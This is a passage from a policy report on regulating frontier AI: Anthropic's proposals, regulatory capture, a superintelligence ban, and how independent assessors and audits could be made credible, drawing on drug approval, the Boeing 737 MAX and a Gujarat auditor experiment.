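In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software blogger complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay to pretraining, because only the company knew the original date. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's staff could probably check the 14-day rule if their work included it. They could report a violation but not stop it, because Anthropic still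 decides whether to train or release a model.

### Whether the rules favour Anthropic

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposes. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, answers that leading laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

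Anthropic has had the opportunity for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. It wrote a bill that would govern its own business and showed it to lawmakers in private. It also had investors to consider, having listed its shares on Nasdaq eleven days before Amodei published the principles.

The proposals only partly fit the charge of capture. A start-up like Argil would be exempt unless it trained very large models and had revenue or research spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford an evaluator. The speed limit would most burden companies that rely heavily on AI to build AI, and Anthropic says Claude already leads about a quarter of that work at the company. The risk of capture is greater in the details, such as who qualifies as an evaluator and which tests count, because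 the leading laboratories know the most about both.

In the other complaint, Le Pogam overlooks the June framework, in which Anthropic proposed court enforcement, equal treatment of developers and limits on the agency's discretion. But these protections against officials also make a dangerous model harder to stop, as the October draft showed. Lawmakers could let an agency block a model immediately for a few weeks and require a judge's approval to extend the block. This would protect the public while the court examined the evidence, and an unjustified block would not last long.

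Payment also makes evaluators less independent. Like the Illinois law, the draft bill would forbid payment that depends on the result, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. Evidence on auditors in other industries gives good reason to worry about this. Anthropic's June framework offered a better solution through random assignment and pooled funding, but the reported terms of the draft include neither.

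### Override of state law

In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless it enacted federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. In a summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, Anthropic said that even then, any override "should be surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

The October draft would have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which covers most of what SB 53 and the Illinois law require. Companies would follow a single set of rules, but people in Illinois could lose their state's audits in exchange for a federal power that might be very hard to use. Incident reports could also arrive later, because Anthropic's framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York and Illinois usually allow 72 hours.

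In November, Amodei took a different position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. Such a bill should also be easier to pass in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who have mostly resisted weakening state safeguards. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may still respond coldly.

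### A ban instead of a test

Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, think no testing regime would be enough, and they have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote on the day Amodei published his principles, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The case for a ban is strongest if nobody knows how to control such a system. AISI's directors expressed similar doubts in their letter to Burnham the day before. If they are right, an evaluator could examine a superintelligent model for months and still be unable to say it was safe, while a ban would not depend on the evaluator's answer.

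Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants a limited slowdown, with stricter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment to protect the American lead. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland's two-month estimate for the speed limit is right and China did not slow down, the limit would use up a sixth to a third of that lead.

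Lifland thinks safety research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He and Amodei disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. A lead of several months may be enough if the remaining work takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten years.

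A ban would also need a workable definition of superintelligence. Nobody has built such a system, so officials would have to define it in advance by its abilities, its training or the computing power behind it. They would outlaw useful, controllable models if they set the limit too low, and might discover that it was too high only after a company had built a superintelligent system. They would still need inspectors inside the laboratories, because a company could train a prohibited model without ever offering it for sale.

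## What makes an assessor believable: evidence from other industries

The power to block a model is useful only if the assessor's findings are true. AI assessors haven't been working long enough for anyone to know which arrangements produce true findings, but other industries have decades of experience. Drug regulators let companies test their own products but judge the evidence themselves. American aviation officials let a manufacturer's employees do part of the official checking. The Indian state of Gujarat made factories hire outside auditors, and later let economists run an experiment on how to make those auditors honest.

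### Medicines: the maker has to prove its case

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works. After laboratory and animal experiments, the company asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, several hundred to several thousand patients receive either the new drug or a comparison, such as a placebo, usually at random. The FDA's scientists then examine the data and decide whether to approve the drug.

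Monitoring continues after approval, because even a trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000.

The company designs, runs and pays for these trials, so the tester is not independent. People can still believe the results because the agency sees the plan before the trial starts, which makes it hard for the company to redefine success afterwards. The agency's scientists can also examine the data themselves, and if the evidence is weak, the drug stays off the market. Under the European Code of Practice, an AI developer also tests its own model and reports to an authority, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer.

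Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of modern AI, wants AI companies to face a similar test. In an interview with The Guardian, which Libnanews dates to 3 November 2026, he proposed that companies give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. Libnanews describes this authority as an international one and Tom's Guide as a federal agency. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* also quotes his comparison with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. Hinton said people learned from it that releasing a product and suing the maker afterwards was the wrong approach. In an earlier podcast, quoted in Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, he estimated that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and called this the least we should have for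 AI.

A drug-style trial would work quite well for some dangers. To find out whether Heron, the imaginary frontier model, helps novices with biological weapons, testers could give half of a group of volunteers access to Heron and the other half only a search engine, then compare how well each half performs harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. Companies also need permission before they test a drug on people, and a similar rule would be useful for AI because the AI attacks of summer 2026 happened during tests.

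Other parts of the comparison with drug approval fail. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), thought drug-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly if governments copied it unchanged, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many different parties are involved in building and using a model. A pill has a fixed formula and a stated use. Libnanews notes that a general model has many uses and can receive new tools after release, so a favourable verdict covers only the uses that somebody examined. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), but each has a particular medical purpose.

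Hinton's test of "more good than harm" is also harder to apply to AI. A patient who takes a drug gets both its benefits and its side effects, and can decide whether the risk is worth taking. Heron's benefits would go mostly to its users, while an attack carried out with it would hurt strangers. A regulator would have to weigh millions of small benefits against a small chance of a disaster, and no trial can measure that chance well. Drug trials also take years, and by the time a trial that long had finished, other developers would probably have published the weights of equally capable models.

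*Certified Safe* still argues that an approval system for frontier AI deserves serious consideration, but it lists three urgent priorities and four further measures that governments should pursue before requiring approval.

### Aircraft: when the manufacturer's staff do the checking

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is Amodei's model for an AI regulator. Congress requires it to run a programme that delegates some certification work to manufacturers such as Boeing, according to Good Morning America. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check on the FAA's behalf that systems and designs meet its requirements. The FAA relies on these engineers because they know the aircraft better than any outsider, and because it would otherwise have to hire many more people.

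The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. House Transportation Committee staff investigated for 18 months, collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews. The committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture.

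Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the results catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or its customers, and was not required to, according to the committee's findings reported in Business Jet Traveler.

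The committee also found several cases in which authorised representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. AirInsight quotes the committee's conclusion that the arrangement creates "inherent conflicts of interest". In 2016, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough. FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

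Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, but the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, thought this made matters worse: "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died." Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades while manufacturers' staff did some of the checking, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. But they show what can go wrong when the person who finds a problem works for the company and has no duty to tell anyone else.

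AI companies could also comply with the rules and still be unsafe. An auditor in Illinois, for example, might find that a developer had followed a poor safety framework perfectly. Embedded evaluators are in a better position than Boeing's representatives because they work inside the company but for someone else. Engineers can tell them about concerns, though this helps only if the evaluators are free to report those concerns to an authority.

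### Pollution in Gujarat: an experiment on auditors

Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year, measures the pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost around 40,000 to do properly. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator trusted the reports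 so little that it hardly reviewed them.

With the regulator's help, the economists randomly put about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

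Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

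About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much readings vary. The fall was modest on average but concentrated among the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped. They caution that the findings may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to audit than an AI model, because two people who test the same chimney should get similar numbers, whereas two honest evaluators can disagree about how dangerous a model is. But the incentive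 to please the client is the same, and Gujarat's experience suggests that certificates, rotation and the threat of punishment can fail if the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

### Eight choices for AI

The first decision is who picks the assessor. Random assignment, as in Gujarat and Anthropic's June framework, keeps assessors from winning work through a reputation for leniency, but the assigned assessor may not know the company's systems or may lack the right specialists. Random assignment also needs enough candidates. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, many more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model.

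Paying assessors from a common fund means they do not depend on the client for their income. The fund also has to pay enough, because an independent auditor who cannot afford to take the measurements is no better than a captured one. Somebody has to set the fee without a market, and may set it too high or too low. METR avoids the problem by taking no payment for its assessments, but a compulsory system could hardly depend on assessors who charge nothing.

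Deep access prevents a company from showing the assessor only its best-behaved product. Brundage and colleagues call this danger "portfolio blindness", since developers also have research models, special versions for customers and internal tools with wider permissions. They want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses access without a good reason. But deep access takes a lot of the company's staff time and gives more people the chance to leak something valuable.

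Re-checks catch assessors who are careless or dishonest. If a Gujarat auditor falsified ten readings, and each had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one would be re-checked is about 89%. For an AI evaluator that did only three large assessments a year and falsified all of them, the chance would be 49%, so a larger share of AI assessments would need re-checking. That is expensive, and it takes qualified people away from testing other models. Paying evaluators for agreement with the re-check, as Gujarat did, would make sense for counts such as how many hacking exercises a model solved, but it might punish an evaluator who found a danger that everyone else had missed.

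Liability for false reports gives assessors something to lose, but it has to come with re-checks. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their licences, but this did little good while hardly anyone checked their readings. If the penalties also cover honest mistakes, assessors may refuse the work or write reports too vague to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen auditors of American public companies since 2002. The American body decides who may do audits, investigates auditors and can fine them.

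Publishing the reports makes it harder for a company or an official to bury a finding, as Boeing did with its test pilot's result. It also lets outsiders look for patterns. In Gujarat, anyone who could see all the audits together might have noticed the suspicious number of readings just below the limit. But publication can give attackers useful information, and staff may tell an assessor less if they expect it to be published. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version.

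A company loses its best excuse for refusing access if its secrets are protected. Companies considering a merger often use "clean teams", people who are allowed to see the other side's confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work in a similar way, on monitored laptops or at the developer's offices. The assessor's test questions also need to be kept from the developer. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and AISI to test a system that protects both sides, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. These precautions slow the work, and strict confidentiality may stop an assessor from warning other companies about a danger they share.

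An appeal protects a developer from an assessor's mistakes, such as a faulty test that makes a harmless model look dangerous. But appeals take time, and a rich company can use them to wear down a small evaluator. The 737 MAX case shows the danger of informal appeals, in which a company persuades the assessor's managers to overrule their experts. A safer procedure would set a short deadline, let the developer correct factual errors in writing, and send any remaining dispute to an independent mediator. The original finding would stay on record whatever the outcome.

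### Four levels of assurance

AI audits differ so much in depth that the word "audited" means little by itself. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance. They also estimate costs, but these estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through queries, and some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
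| **2. Moderate** | Several months or more | Some of the models' inner workings, decision records and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **3. High** | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
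| **4. Very high** | Continuous | Everything above, plus checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence that Heron can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor might have repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At the third, the auditor could say that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, because its records account for all of its computing power.

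The fourth level is meant for situations in which each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China. It would need several independently chosen audit teams and rewards for employees who reported hidden computing power.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected the second level to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, with heavy investment. Much of the recent testing was very shallow by this measure. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, less than the few weeks expected at the first level.

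The levels would make it harder for a company to pass off a brief test as a thorough one. But they mostly describe how much time, access and independence the auditors had. They cannot guarantee that the auditors used their access well, so even a high-level audit would need an occasional re-check.

### Competing private regulators under licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private organisations much more power. Under their proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government would require AI companies to contract with and pay a private regulator. The regulator could impose requirements on the company and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. The government would supervise the market to make sure it serves the public.

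An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), proposes that the government license several regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve. The regulators may compete for clients, for instance by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to reach those outcomes, but not by offering less safety. For example, the government might decide that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to get hacking help from a model should succeed. One regulator might require certain filters and another might test the finished product every week, and Heron's developer could choose between them.

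This could produce better methods faster than a single agency would, and private regulators could pay the salaries that experts expect. But the developer chooses and pays its regulator, as factories did in Gujarat, so the system depends on the government noticing when a regulator is too lenient. The government could measure how often hacking requests succeed fairly easily, but the risk of rare disasters is much harder to measure. Suppose the companies under a lenient regulator together have a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those under a strict one have a 0.2% chance. After five years, the lenient regulator would still have a clean record about 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the strict one, so the government would usually have no failures to judge either of them by.

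*Both eyes open* (2023), which models the incentives in such a market, raises a more basic doubt about whether enough private regulators would exist. Staff at AI companies might leave to start some, but the new firms might not survive, or AI companies might buy them. A regulator would have only about five frontier developers as customers, so it could lose a large share of its income if it lost one contract.

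### A government tester

A government can also employ the testers itself, as Britain and the United States already do for voluntary tests. Khan points out that the American government certifies private assessors for cloud computing services because there are too many for it to check, and asks why it could not examine the few frontier laboratories directly. A government tester would also have easier access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and would not need a fee from the company it was testing. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private testers may become reasonable as the number of models and internal uses grows.

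A government tester is not necessarily independent of politics or of the industry. FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts, and CAISI stopped publishing its assessments because the administration ordered it to. A law could help by making a testing agency's director hard to dismiss and requiring the agency to publish its technical findings before officials decide what to do about them.

### Expertise, independence and speed

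Private auditors and private regulators can pay more than a government, so they should find it easier to hire experts. But the government has knowledge they lack, especially about real attackers. Khan notes that special hiring powers, like those Congress granted for its semiconductor programme, would let an agency recruit faster but not close the pay gap with industry.

A government tester depends least on the developer's money, and a private regulator chosen by the developer depends on it most. A private auditor could be almost as financially independent as a government tester if an agency assigned it and a common fund paid it. Brundage and colleagues would require that, from their third audit level up, the payment come from somewhere other than the audited company. Auditing five developers a year at the second level would cost at least $5 million, which is about half of CAISI's 2026 budget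 but very little for the companies.

Speed depends partly on each system's setup time. Private audits at the first level already exist. Khan thinks government testing could start sooner than a certified industry of private assessors, which the government would have to build from almost nothing. A market of licensed regulators would probably take longest, because it needs a law, measurable goals and several new organisations. But once it existed, its regulators could change their methods without waiting for an agency to rewrite its rules.

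Several months is too long to hold back every new model for an assessment, but most of a company does not change with each release. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year, while software continuously monitors settings that can change from day to day. An assessor that already knew the company could then concentrate on what was new about Heron.

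All three systems would draw on the same small group of people. Khan writes that no meaningful pool of qualified auditors for frontier AI exists today. Putting six evaluators in each of five laboratories, as METR has done at Anthropic, would take 30 people, about as many as work at the American federal centre. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with certificates in different specialities, so that a lead auditor could bring in a biologist or a security expert. That would widen the pool, but new auditors would still need experience with frontier models, which few people can get outside the laboratories.

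Assessors will therefore often have worked for the companies they assess, or will hope to work for them. Cooling-off periods reduce this conflict of interest but worsen the shortage. If qualified people came in equal numbers from five laboratories, barring them from assessing their former employer would exclude about a fifth of them from any one assessment. Barring them from all assessments for two years after leaving a laboratory would do much more harm, because it would exclude the people who know the newest models best.
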